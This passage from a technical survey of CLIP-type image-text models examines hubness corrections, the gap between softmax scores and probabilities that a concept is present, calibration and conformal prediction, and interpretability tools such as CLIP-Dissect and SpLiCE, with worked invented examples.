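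| | Skewness | 2.71 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| MSCOCO, caption for an image | Accuracy | 50.0 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| | Skewness | 3.78 | 2.21 | 1.53 |
| Flickr30k, image for a caption | Accuracy | 59.0 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| | Skewness | 2.78 | 4.06 | 4.14 |

Both corrections worked on MSCOCO. On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, they increased hubness and slightly reduced accuracy in searches for images. Other groups started from nearly the same uncorrected accuracy on Flickr30k but got very different results. Chowdhury and colleagues report a gain of 6.4 points for the dual inverted softmax, and *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports a gain of 8.0 points for the ordinary version. Chowdhury's group tuned the settings on held-out training pairs, so a poor choice of scale may explain the loss that Wang and colleagues found, but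 nobody has tested this. Given these conflicting results, users who can't tune the scale can't count on a gain.

Lower skewness doesn't guarantee better results either. For the video model X-CLIP on the MSVD collection, the inverted softmax raised skewness from 0.65 to 1.87, yet accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.1 percent.

Wang and colleagues also report that CSLS reduced accuracy in video search, for example from 41.9 percent to between 37.5 and 40.3 percent on the ActivityNet collection. This is weak evidence against CSLS because they changed its formula. Both penalties in their printed version depend only on the query, so they could not change the order of the videos. Since accuracy did change, their software must have computed something else.

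Nearest neighbour normalization raised CLIP's accuracy on MSCOCO from 30.4 to 37.5 percent for finding images and from 50.0 to 53.7 percent for finding captions. SigLIP gained 3.1 and 4.5 points. When CLIP searched for images, one photograph matched 162 captions before correction, but none matched more than 48 afterwards. Models that already had further training on MSCOCO or Flickr30k mostly gained less, with a few losses of up to 0.7 points. A version of CLIP with further training on MSCOCO gained only 1.5 points in finding that dataset's images. Some of the original CLIP's gain may therefore come from information about the dataset contained in the bank.

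These findings show that popularity causes many wrong first results and that a simple penalty can correct a good share of them, but the design of the benchmarks limits how far they apply to inspection. Every photograph in MSCOCO has five captions, so an ideal search would choose each photograph about equally often, and one that comes first for 162 captions must be wrong for most of them. Concepts, however, differ in how often they apply. "Outdoors" may be true of half the images in a collection and "wheelchair" of three, so correct descriptions would use "outdoors" far more often.

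Sinkhorn normalization, the basis of the 2025 paper's method, takes this correction furthest. In its standard form, it exponentiates the scores, then rescales rows and columns in turn until the row totals are equal and the column totals are equal. The paper reports that it raised CLIP's accuracy in finding MSCOCO images from 30.5 to 40.8 percent, compared with 38.6 for the inverted softmax. Applied to the invented table at a scale of 100, it gives 0.89 for the dog photo with "dog", 0.89 for the car photo with "car" and 0.78 for the beach photo with "snapshot", the best result of any method. But if a second dog photo with the same scores replaces the beach photo, each dog photo gets 0.50 for "dog" and 0.49 for "snapshot". The method must give "snapshot" the same total as "dog", so it splits both phrases between the two dog photos.

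In a test closer to inspection, Chowdhury and colleagues also searched for pictures of people in 23 occupations with captions such as "the supervisor and their computer". In CLIP's first six results, the share of men exceeded the share of women by 34.8 percentage points on average. Nearest neighbour normalization reduced this gap to 7.2 points and raised the share of searches whose first result showed the right occupation from 56.5 to 69.6 percent. The method calculates each picture's penalty from its scores with general MSCOCO captions, so much of the original imbalance probably came from the pictures' offsets rather than from a specific link between men and these occupations. An audit should report the gap both before and after correction, since a search engine that uses raw CLIP scores will still show more men.

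### When the concept really is common

Like centring, these corrections lower the score of a concept that most of the collection really shows, and the drop can be large enough to change a label. In an invented album of 100 photographs, 90 show a dog. "Dog" scores 0.27 with each of those 90 and 0.18 with each of the other ten. "Wolf" scores 0.20 with one dog photograph, whose dog looks a little like a wolf, and 0.15 with each of the other 99. If the album serves as its own bank, the photograph of the wolf-like dog gets the following scores.

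| Method | "dog" | "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Standardized score | 0.33 | 9.9 |
| Inverted softmax, scale 100 | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbour normalization, $k=10$, $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 0.045 |
| CSLS, $k=10$, without the image's own term | 0.27 | 0.245 |

Three of the four corrections replace a correct label with a wrong one. CSLS keeps the right order because it applies only half the penalty, though that was its weakness with "snapshot". No single penalty strength suits both cases, since the scores alone don't show whether a phrase is popular because of its position in the space or because it is true of most of the images. Lin and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier training methods that penalize all hubs alike, including the relevant ones.

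As with centring, a broader reference set helps. If one reference image in ten shows a dog and "dog" keeps the same two scores, the photograph's standardized score for "dog" rises from 0.33 to 3. But the bank must also resemble the collection. When Chowdhury and colleagues used Flickr30k captions as the bank for finding MSCOCO images, CLIP's gain shrank from 7.1 to 3.0 points, although both datasets contain captioned everyday photographs.

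The choice of bank also changes the numbers. Adding an exact copy of the dog photo to the three invented photographs lowers the original's inverted softmax value for "dog" from 0.9998 to 0.50. A threshold set with one bank therefore has no fixed meaning with another, even for the same model, image and phrase.

Lin and colleagues point out that all these corrections depend on knowing the data's distribution, and they propose reducing hubness during training instead. Their training objective subtracts an item's average similarity to the other modality when selecting which neighbours to pull closer. This may improve search, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what an existing model represents, because the retrained model has different embeddings.

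## From a score to a claim that a concept is present

Corrections for offsets and hubs change which phrase ranks first, but they do not turn a score into evidence that a photograph shows a dog. A softmax does not do this either. It produces numbers between 0 and 1, but they estimate which phrase on a list belongs with the image, assuming that exactly one does.

### Why a softmax is not a probability of presence

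At CLIP's scale of 100, a cosine gap of $g$ multiplies the odds between two phrases by $e^{100g}$. A gap of 0.01 multiplies them by 2.7, and a gap of 0.05 by 148. The beach photo in the table of nine invented scores contains no dog, but it has a cosine of 0.18 with both "dog" and "car", so a softmax over those two anchors gives each of them 50 percent. Adding "snapshot", which scores 0.24, as a third anchor gives "snapshot" 99.5 percent and leaves about 0.25 percent for each of the others.

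True phrases also compete with each other. If "a dog" and "an animal" are the only phrases on the list and have equal cosines with a picture of a dog, each gets 50 percent, although both are true. Adding phrases to the list lowers each one's percentage. A phrase that leads every competitor by 0.05 gets 99.3 percent on a list of two, 60 percent on a list of 100 and 13 percent on a list of 1,000. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of how such models value works in the Metropolitan Museum's archives, notes that its softmax scores depend on the temperature and the number of prompts.

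A softmax therefore supports only comparisons between the listed anchors for one input. The table lists other methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it requires | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile for each anchor | Reference images | Comparing inputs for one anchor; the number by itself if no reference image shows the concept |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | One more phrase | Comparing inputs for one anchor |
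| Threshold for each anchor | Images labelled for the concept | The number by itself, as a yes or no |
| Logistic or isotonic calibration | More labels, and the concept's frequency | The number by itself, as a probability |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled images from the same source as the new ones | Comparing anchors for one input, or the number by itself for one concept |
| Test of a concept's importance | A classifier and many images | None of the three; it concerns the classifier |

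### Percentiles against a reference set

To compute a percentile, score $n$ reference images against the anchor and count the $c$ images that score at least as high as the new one. Then

$$p=\frac{c+1}{n+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 reference images score at least as high, $p$ is 0.01. The anchor offset does not affect $p$, but an image that scores high with every phrase will get a low $p$ for many of them.

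With an ordinary reference set, a low $p$ shows only that the image ranks high for this phrase, and a correct match with a common concept again looks weak.

If none of the reference images shows the concept, the score by itself can count as evidence that the concept is present. A new image without the concept then has at most a 1 percent chance of reaching $p\le 0.01$, provided it is like a random draw from the same source as the reference images. But if the concept is "dog", dog-free images from a general collection may mostly show buildings and food, while the likely false alarms are wolves, cats and empty kennels. The 1 percent rate doesn't apply to a collection full of those.

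### Neutral prompts

A user can also subtract the image's score for a vague phrase from its score for the concept. This cancels the input offset and the overall constant. Subtracting the invented scores for "snapshot" from those for "dog" gives −0.02 for the dog photo, −0.06 for the beach photo and −0.10 for the car photo. These differences separate the beach and car photos, whose plain cosines with "dog" were equal.

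The difference is useful for ranking images, but zero does not reliably separate images that contain the concept from those that don't. An ideal model would give a positive difference to every phrase that occurs unusually often with the image, but real anchors have their own offsets, and here even the dog photo has a negative difference.

*Language Models in the Loop* (2022) applies a related correction to language models. It keeps the prompt but replaces the input with empty content such as "N/A", then uses the resulting probabilities to adjust for the prompt's bias. The equivalent for CLIP would be to score each anchor against blank images to estimate the anchor offset rather than the input offset. This estimate could be poor because blank images are unlike photographs.

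### Why negated prompts fail

"A photo with no dog" fails as a rival to "a photo of a dog" because a phrase that mentions a dog tends to score high with pictures of dogs, with or without "no". *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this with questions that offer four captions for a photograph, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On MSCOCO photographs, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose correctly 69.1 percent of the time when the right caption was a positive statement and 6.8 percent when it was only a denial. On a second collection, the figure for denials was 3.3 percent.

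*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better than the original CLIP on such questions. Training data contain few good examples of negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 percent of training captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that those captions often don't match their pictures. People also tend to mention an absence where they would expect the object, as in "a kitchen with no toaster", so even an ideal model might associate "no toaster" with scenes where toasters are common.

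The embeddings may still contain some usable information about negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and they could manipulate it to steer the model toward handling negation better. A user who only types "no dog" doesn't get this benefit.

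Pokhrel and colleagues score a denial without using the negated phrase. They measure evidence $e$ for the object and score the denial as $2c-e$, where $c$ is a reference value between typical scores for presence and absence. Strong evidence for a chair lowers the score of "no chair". The method raised accuracy on denials from 6.8 to 68.1 percent, and to 84.5 percent in a version that also used the competing captions.

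Some of the higher figure doesn't come from the photograph. When Pokhrel and colleagues took the evidence about objects from a different image, the second version still answered 48.6 percent of these questions correctly. The method also can't distinguish an absent object from one that is small, hidden or hard for the model to recognize.

### Thresholds from labelled examples

Setting a threshold requires labelled images with and without the concept. The user scores both groups and chooses a cutoff, for instance the one that best balances missed objects against false alarms. The user can then read a single score as a yes or no, but only for that anchor and model and for images like the labelled ones.

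A cutoff chosen for one phrase may not suit another. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024) used CLIP to select images for testing automated driving systems. The best cutoffs for four prompts, including "snow", correspond to cosines of 0.240, 0.260, 0.246 and 0.221. The paper also derives cutoffs without labels, by fitting bell curves to the distribution of scores. These came within 0.017 of the best ones, but the method works only if the concept visibly changes the distribution, and a concept present in three images out of 10,000 would not.

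*SpaceVLM* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that the embeddings of a concept's images form a compact region, so a single cosine threshold can determine whether an embedding belongs to it. It supports this with histograms for CIFAR-100, where each picture shows a single category. Thresholding is harder for photographs of whole scenes, since a dog may occupy only a corner of the picture.

Pokhrel and colleagues tested one threshold shared by many objects. They scored 300,000 web images and used an object detector to label which objects were present. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.90, although the detector's errors affect this figure.

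Even so, such a threshold would work badly for rare objects. If the scores with and without the object follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.90 allows a threshold that detects 82 percent of the images with the object and wrongly accepts 18 percent of those without it. If one image in 100 shows the object, only about 4 percent of the accepted images will show it.

A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms, but confirming that the false-alarm rate is low takes many labeled images. Even if none of 300 images without the concept scores above the cutoff, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

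### Turning scores into probabilities

Calibration maps each score to a number that matches an observed frequency. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ to the labelled examples:

$$P(\text{present}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

The probability is 50 percent at $s=-b/a$. Pokhrel and colleagues fitted this boundary at 0.215 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.147 for a model of the same size trained on LAION-2B.

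The fitted probability depends on how common the concept was among the labelled examples. If its share changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ but the scores with and without it keep the same distributions, the user must add

$$\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

to $as+b$. Suppose half the labelled images show a dog, and a score of 0.215 means 50 percent. In a collection where one image in 100 shows a dog, the same score means 1 percent.

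This may explain part of a result that Pokhrel and colleagues attribute to sample size. Their boundary was 0.234 with 20,000 images, 0.217 with 150,000 and 0.215 with 300,000. They mention that the smallest sample was imbalanced, and a different share of positive examples would move the boundary even at the same sample size.

With few labels, a logistic fit can become too confident. *Balancing Predictive Relevance of Ligand Biochemical Activities* (2021), a paper on drug research, describes Platt's remedy, which changes the training targets. The target for the $N_p$ positive examples changes from 1 to $(N_p+1)/(N_p+2)$, and the target for the $N_n$ negative examples changes from 0 to $1/(N_n+2)$. With 10 positive examples, the positive target is 0.92.

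Isotonic calibration instead fits a series of steps that never go down. It assumes nothing else about the curve's shape, but it can fit noise in a small sample. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on scores for written art criticism. With 50 labels, the average error was 0.457 for logistic calibration and 0.461 for isotonic, both slightly worse than the 0.454 without calibration. With 200 labels, the errors fell to 0.447 and 0.443. The scores were not CLIP cosines, but the result shows that a few dozen labels may be too few to help.

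Neither method reverses the order of two images' scores for an anchor. If an anchor's scores track an object's usual surroundings instead of the object itself, calibration can make the probabilities correct on average without fixing the ranking.

### How well calibrated CLIP-type models are

Most published measurements concern the softmax over a list of categories. Researchers group predictions by the probability of the chosen category and compare the average probability in each group with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted average of these differences:

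$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $m$. A low ECE means that the model is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. Every test image belongs to one category on the list, so the measure says nothing about pictures that match none of them.

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 11 collections, with and without test-time prompt tuning. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each image to make the model's combined prediction for altered copies of that image more decisive.

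| Model | Average ECE | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4.33% | 1.98% | 8.24% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, tuned | 11.30% | 4.31% | 20.96% |
| SigLIP | 5.10% | 0.69% | 15.99% |
| SigLIP, tuned | 7.24% | 0.81% | 19.90% |

Tuning raised CLIP's average accuracy only from 63.95 to 65.19 percent, so most of the added calibration error is unjustified confidence. Setting a temperature for each image to return the model's confidence to its untuned level reduced the average calibration error to 4.28 percent without changing any prediction.

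The wording of the prompt matters too. In the same study, the untuned model's error ranged from 4.19 to 6.50 percent across seven templates on harder variants of ImageNet. *C-TPT* (2024) compared 80 templates and found that some with similar accuracy had clearly different calibration errors.

Temperature is the usual adjustment, and one value transfers fairly well between tasks. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) fitted a temperature to ImageNet for each of nine CLIP models and applied it to three other datasets with different prompts. For a ViT-B/16 model, this reduced the average error from 6.34 to 2.22 percent. Fitting the temperature to labels from each test dataset reduced it to 0.91 percent. The other eight models also improved with the transferred temperature, and improved further with temperatures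 fitted to the test datasets.

The best temperatures were about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. Dividing CLIP's scale of 100 by 1.55 lowers it to about 65, so a cosine gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.9 instead of 2.7. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) likewise found that a temperature fitted on ordinary images also reduced the error on unusual ones.

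Levine and colleagues call CLIP miscalibrated, while *Bridging the Confidence Gap* calls it generally well calibrated. Their measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest. The transformer models that Levine and colleagues tested had calibration errors of 3 to 7 percent, and only two smaller networks trained on far less data exceeded 26 percent.

Fine-tuning makes old calibrations unreliable. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) found that calibration on the categories used for tuning didn't carry over to new ones. On new categories, temperature scaling made the tuned model's calibration worse. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reduced calibration error on both kinds of category by adding terms to the training objective, one of which keeps the mean and spread of the text embeddings close to their original values. *How (Mis)calibrated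 is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that when several parties trained a shared CLIP model without pooling their data, tuning the encoders balanced accuracy and calibration better than tuning the prompts.

### Whether SigLIP gives usable probabilities

SigLIP computes a separate probability for each image-text pair, so adding "snapshot" to the list of prompts doesn't change the result for "dog", as it would with a softmax. But the probabilities still depend on a bias term that reflects how rare matching pairs are in a training batch, so they can't be used as probabilities that a concept is present.

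In the earlier invented example, one photograph in ten shows a dog, and 90 percent of the photographs captioned "a dog" show one, so the caption is 9 times as common with a dog photo as chance would predict. At training odds of 1 to 32,767, an ideal model gives the correct caption "a dog" a probability of 9/32,776, or about 0.03 percent. It gives the correct caption "a borzoi" 2.7 percent, because that caption is 900 times as common with a borzoi photo as chance would predict.

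Removing the training odds doesn't give the probability of presence either. The result would be 90 percent for "a dog" on the dog photo but 50 percent for "a photo" on every photograph, even though that description is always true. To get the probability of presence, a user still has to calibrate each anchor on labelled images.

Applying a softmax to the scores makes them depend on the list again. *Language as a Label* (2025) tried this with pictures of everyday postures and found that one shared temperature worked less well for SigLIP than for CLIP-type models. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports errors for a SigLIP model that range from 0.92 to 12.72 percent across seven collections, so a user can't assume that a small error on one collection means a small error on another.

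### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels with a guaranteed error rate instead of a probability. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, describe the common version. For each of $n$ labelled images, the user computes a number that is large when the true label looks implausible, such as 1 minus its softmax probability. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these numbers, with

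$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

The set for a new image contains every label whose number doesn't exceed the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the number for its true label is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the set includes the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated.

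With a list of categories, the guarantee concerns the comparison of anchors for one image and assumes that the true label is on the list. The same reasoning applies to a test for a single concept. If the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score among 99 images that show a wheelchair, a new image with a wheelchair has at most a 10 percent chance of scoring below it. A second cutoff, set from images without wheelchairs, limits false alarms in the same way. An image that scores between the two cutoffs may remain undecided.

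The guarantee is an average and depends on the source of the images. Sharma and Dutta calibrated CLIP, SigLIP and a model from the OpenCLIP project on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming for sets that include the true label 90 percent of the time. On sketches of the same categories, the sets included it about 86 percent of the time. But the rate was below 70 percent in 10 to 12 percent of the categories, and zero in the worst one.

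Setting a separate threshold for each category did not solve this, because the thresholds learned from photographs had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 with the ones the sketches required. Raising the target to 99.9 percent increased CLIP's coverage of the worst category to only 31 percent, even though the sets contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 categories.

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) points out that using the same labelled images for adapting the model and for calibration breaks the guarantee, because the adapted model no longer scores those images as it would new ones. *Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction* (Kumar, Tuwani and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal prediction to captions instead, testing whether a new caption is too unlike the training captions for the user to rely on its scores.

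### Testing whether a classifier depends on a concept

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, provide significance tests for a different claim, that a classifier's output $\hat Y$ depends on the score $Z_j$ for concept $j$. The null hypothesis is that the two are statistically independent.

The test takes the form of a betting game. It draws two images and compares their real pairs of output and concept score with pairs in which it has swapped the scores. If the null hypothesis is true, swapping makes no systematic difference. The wealth starts at $K_0=1$ and changes with each round:

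$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t).$$

Here $v_t$ is the share of the wealth that is bet, and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, which lies between −1 and 1 and tends to be positive when the real pairs show a dependence. Under the null hypothesis, the expected payoff is zero, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects independence when the wealth reaches 20. The wealth usually reaches 20 in fewer rounds when the dependence is stronger, so the number of rounds can also be used to rank the concepts.

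Two further versions address narrower claims. One tests whether a concept's score adds information once the other concepts' scores are known. For example, a classifier's output for "dog" may depend on "stick" only because pictures with sticks often show tails and paws. The other tests whether a concept's score affects the output for a single image.

A positive result for "stick" shows that the output depends on the "stick" score, but it doesn't show that any image contains a stick. The simplest version of the test is also sensitive to offsets. If the classifier's output is itself a raw cosine, an image that scores high with every phrase will have both a high output and a high concept score, so the two can be dependent even when they are unrelated in meaning. Accounting for the other concepts' scores should remove much of this effect.

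### The cost of testing many anchors

Researchers who inspect an image often test a whole vocabulary. With 1,000 anchors, each tested at the 1 percent level, an image that contains none of the concepts will produce 10 false alarms on average. If the image contains five of the concepts and the tests detect all of them, about 10 of the 15 reported concepts will still be false alarms. The false alarms also cluster in certain images, because an image with a high input offset exceeds many thresholds at once.

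The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 anchors, keeping the chance of any false alarm on an image to 1 percent requires a level of 0.00001 for each anchor. A percentile computed from $n$ reference images can't go below $1/(n+1)$, so each anchor needs at least 99,999 reference images that don't contain its concept.

Limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings, is less strict. In Teneggi and Sulam's version for $m$ concepts, the first concept must reach a wealth of $m/\alpha$, the second $m/(2\alpha)$ and the third $m/(3\alpha)$. At the 5 percent level, these thresholds are 400, 200 and 133 for 20 concepts. For 1,000 concepts, the first threshold is 20,000.

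Measured cosines also require a higher threshold when the list of phrases is longer. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) set a threshold using 5,000 images of handwritten digits, which show none of the concepts on its list. It took each image's highest score across all the phrases, then added one standard deviation to the largest of these scores. The threshold averaged 0.274 with 20 phrases, 0.284 with 40 and 0.303 with 200. A cosine of 0.29 would therefore count as a detection with 20 or 40 phrases but not with 200.

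## What inspection tools do with these scores, and how they are checked

Inspection tools usually combine thousands of cosine scores into a name for a neuron, a list of concepts for an image, or an explanation of a classification. Each step of combining them can remove an offset or add a new one. A tool can also do well on its own benchmark even if its labels are wrong.

### Naming a neuron

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes a way to name the neurons of any vision network without labelled images. The user supplies a set of probe images and a list of concepts. The tool uses CLIP to compute the inner product of every image with every concept, and records the neuron's average activation on each image. It then picks the concept whose scores across the images best match the activations. It does not centre the image or text vectors.

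The match can itself be measured with a cosine, between the neuron's activations and a concept's scores on the same images, but this works badly. Suppose a neuron responds to only one of ten images. The correct concept scores 0.26 with that image and 0.20 with the other nine, and a second concept scores 0.14 and 0.10. Their cosines with the activations are 0.40 and 0.42. The second concept has the higher cosine, even though its score rises by less, because its baseline is lower. Subtracting each concept's average and comparing inner products would rank the correct concept first, with 0.054 against 0.036. Oikarinen and Weng suggest another cause, that the cosine gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron.

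Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, starts with a softmax over the concepts for each image, which cancels the image's own offset. It then combines the probabilities over the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron $k$ most, and subtracts a term for the concept's popularity:

$$\text{sim}(t,k)=\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the concept's average probability over all neurons in the layer. The penalty resembles the hub corrections, with the layer's neurons as the reference set. "Soft" means that images have different weights, from 0.998 for the most activating image down to 0.97 for the hundredth.

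Oikarinen and Weng tested the measures on the output neurons of a network trained on ImageNet, where each neuron's correct name is one of the 1,000 category names. The table shows how often each measure gave the correct name with three sets of probe images.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Comparison of ranks | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
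| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

The measures differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much the popularity penalty contributes. Accuracy also depends heavily on the probe images, ranging from 46.2 to 95.0 percent with the same neurons, concepts and measure.

Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no pictures of birds, the tool correctly named 22 of 59 output neurons for bird species. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Oikarinen and Weng present this as a strength, but it also means that the tool can name a neuron after something that none of the probe images show. A hidden neuron named "heron" this way may actually respond to long grey shapes near water. Output neurons are the easy case because training gave each one a named category. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5 percent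 of the descriptions a good match.

### Writing an embedding as a sum of concepts

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, express an image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. Their vocabulary consists of 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from web captions. They centre the images on the mean of MSCOCO's training images and the concepts on the mean of the vocabulary, then restore unit length. For a centred image $z$ and a matrix $C$ with one concept per column, they look for weights $w_j\ge 0$ that minimize

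$$\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most weights at zero. A concept gets a positive weight only if its inner product with the part of $z$ that the other concepts leave unexplained is greater than $\lambda$.

A zero weight therefore doesn't mean that a concept is absent. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and a photograph has centred cosines of 0.50 with "dog", 0.42 with "puppy" and 0.25 with "grass". "Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and "grass" has a cosine of 0 with both. "Dog" gets a weight of 0.30, which accounts for 0.24 of the match with "puppy". The remaining 0.18 is below $\lambda$, so "puppy" gets a weight of zero, while "grass" gets 0.05 even though its cosine with the photograph is much lower.

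Bhalla and colleagues found that the method did worse without the centring step on all three of their measures: zero-shot accuracy, reconstruction of the original embedding, and agreement with the words in human captions. The last measure compares words in CLIP's own embedding space, so it isn't an independent check on CLIP.

They also replaced the vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors. Measured by cosine, the real vocabulary often reconstructed the embeddings no better than the random vectors did, but it preserved far more zero-shot accuracy. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the names fit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings also contain non-semantic information, which words can't capture.

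The method assumes that the embeddings of concepts add. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the embedding of the combined image as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the true embedding. Part of this agreement arises because the cloud of embeddings is off-centre, which gives even unrelated images a positive cosine. If three unrelated images all have cosines of 0.47 with one another, the average that Liang and colleagues found for CLIP on MSCOCO, the same fit gives weights of 0.32 and a cosine of 0.55. The measured 0.76 is higher than this, so it still supports additivity, but less strongly than it would if unrelated images had cosines near zero.

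People can use the tool to find leads in a dataset and then check them by hand. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the category "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the category "woman" showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

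### Naming directions in CLIP's weights

*From Weights to Concepts* applies a similar decomposition to the attention heads of CLIP's image transformer, which move information between image patches. It takes the matrix that determines what each head passes on and uses singular value decomposition to split it into pairs of directions. The head reads from one direction in each pair and writes to the other. The last four layers of the ViT-L/14 model have 4,096 pairs in total, with 16 heads per layer and 64 pairs per head. The method describes each writing direction with a few concepts, adding them one at a time. It favours concepts that match the part of the direction not yet explained and resemble those already chosen. The five concepts chosen for one direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

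*From Weights to Concepts* calls its method data-free, but the method subtracts the mean embedding of CC12M, a large image collection, from each direction. This step is questionable because a complete image embedding includes the average offset of all images, but a direction that a single head adds may not. Suppose two unit-length writing directions are at right angles to each other and to the image mean, whose length is 0.69. Subtracting the mean from both and rescaling them to unit length raises their cosine from 0 to 0.32, so centring creates the shared component it is supposed to remove.

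The method's rule for choosing concepts makes the lists coherent, so their coherence is not evidence that they are correct. The size of the vocabulary also affects how well the lists reconstruct a direction. The paper's best reconstructions use ConceptNet, which has 1.35 million concepts. A vocabulary this large would help even if its directions were random, because the nearest of 1.35 million random directions in 768 dimensions has an expected cosine of about 0.18 with any given vector, compared with 0.13 for the nearest of 3,500.

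Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the names determined which directions to remove. The experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. A language model read the concept lists and picked the directions related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the strengths of those directions to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random.

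| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

If the names were unrelated to what the directions do, this selection should have worked no better than a random one. However, the test supports only a broad category and does not show that a direction called "winter in valley" is about valleys. A second experiment gave weaker results. Suppressing the directions named after violence, nudity and other unsafe content should have made unsafe queries return safe results more often, but the rate rose only from 29.3 to 29.5 percent for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 percent for image queries.

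### Splitting a zero-shot score into concepts

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, break down the score between an image and a category name. For an image vector $v$, a category vector $t$ and concept vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, their score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j).$$

Each term is large if the image and the category name both score high with concept $j$. The concept vectors start as the text embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers". Training then adjusts them with one objective that keeps them near the original phrases and another that makes the resulting probabilities match CLIP's. The method does not centre any vectors.

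Before training, classifying images by this score gave 1.3 percent accuracy on the 80 ImageNet categories later used in training and zero on the other 20. A model that gave every image the same label, one of those 80, would get the same figures. This is probably because the phrases are off-centre. According to the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, the average cosine between two phrases is 0.69. The phrases' common direction then accounts for at least 69 percent of their total squared length, and the category name closest to that direction can get the highest score for every image.

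Centring the phrases would have tested this explanation, but the paper's ablations don't include it. Crowding can't be the full explanation, because the trained vectors have an even higher average cosine, 0.75, and still classify well. Training may have turned their common direction so that category names hardly differ along it.

After training, the concept vectors have an average cosine of 0.65 with their own phrases. This does not establish that the vectors kept their meaning, because two different phrases have an average cosine of 0.69, yet the paper takes it as evidence that they did. A better test would be to check whether each trained vector is closer to its own phrase than to the other phrases.

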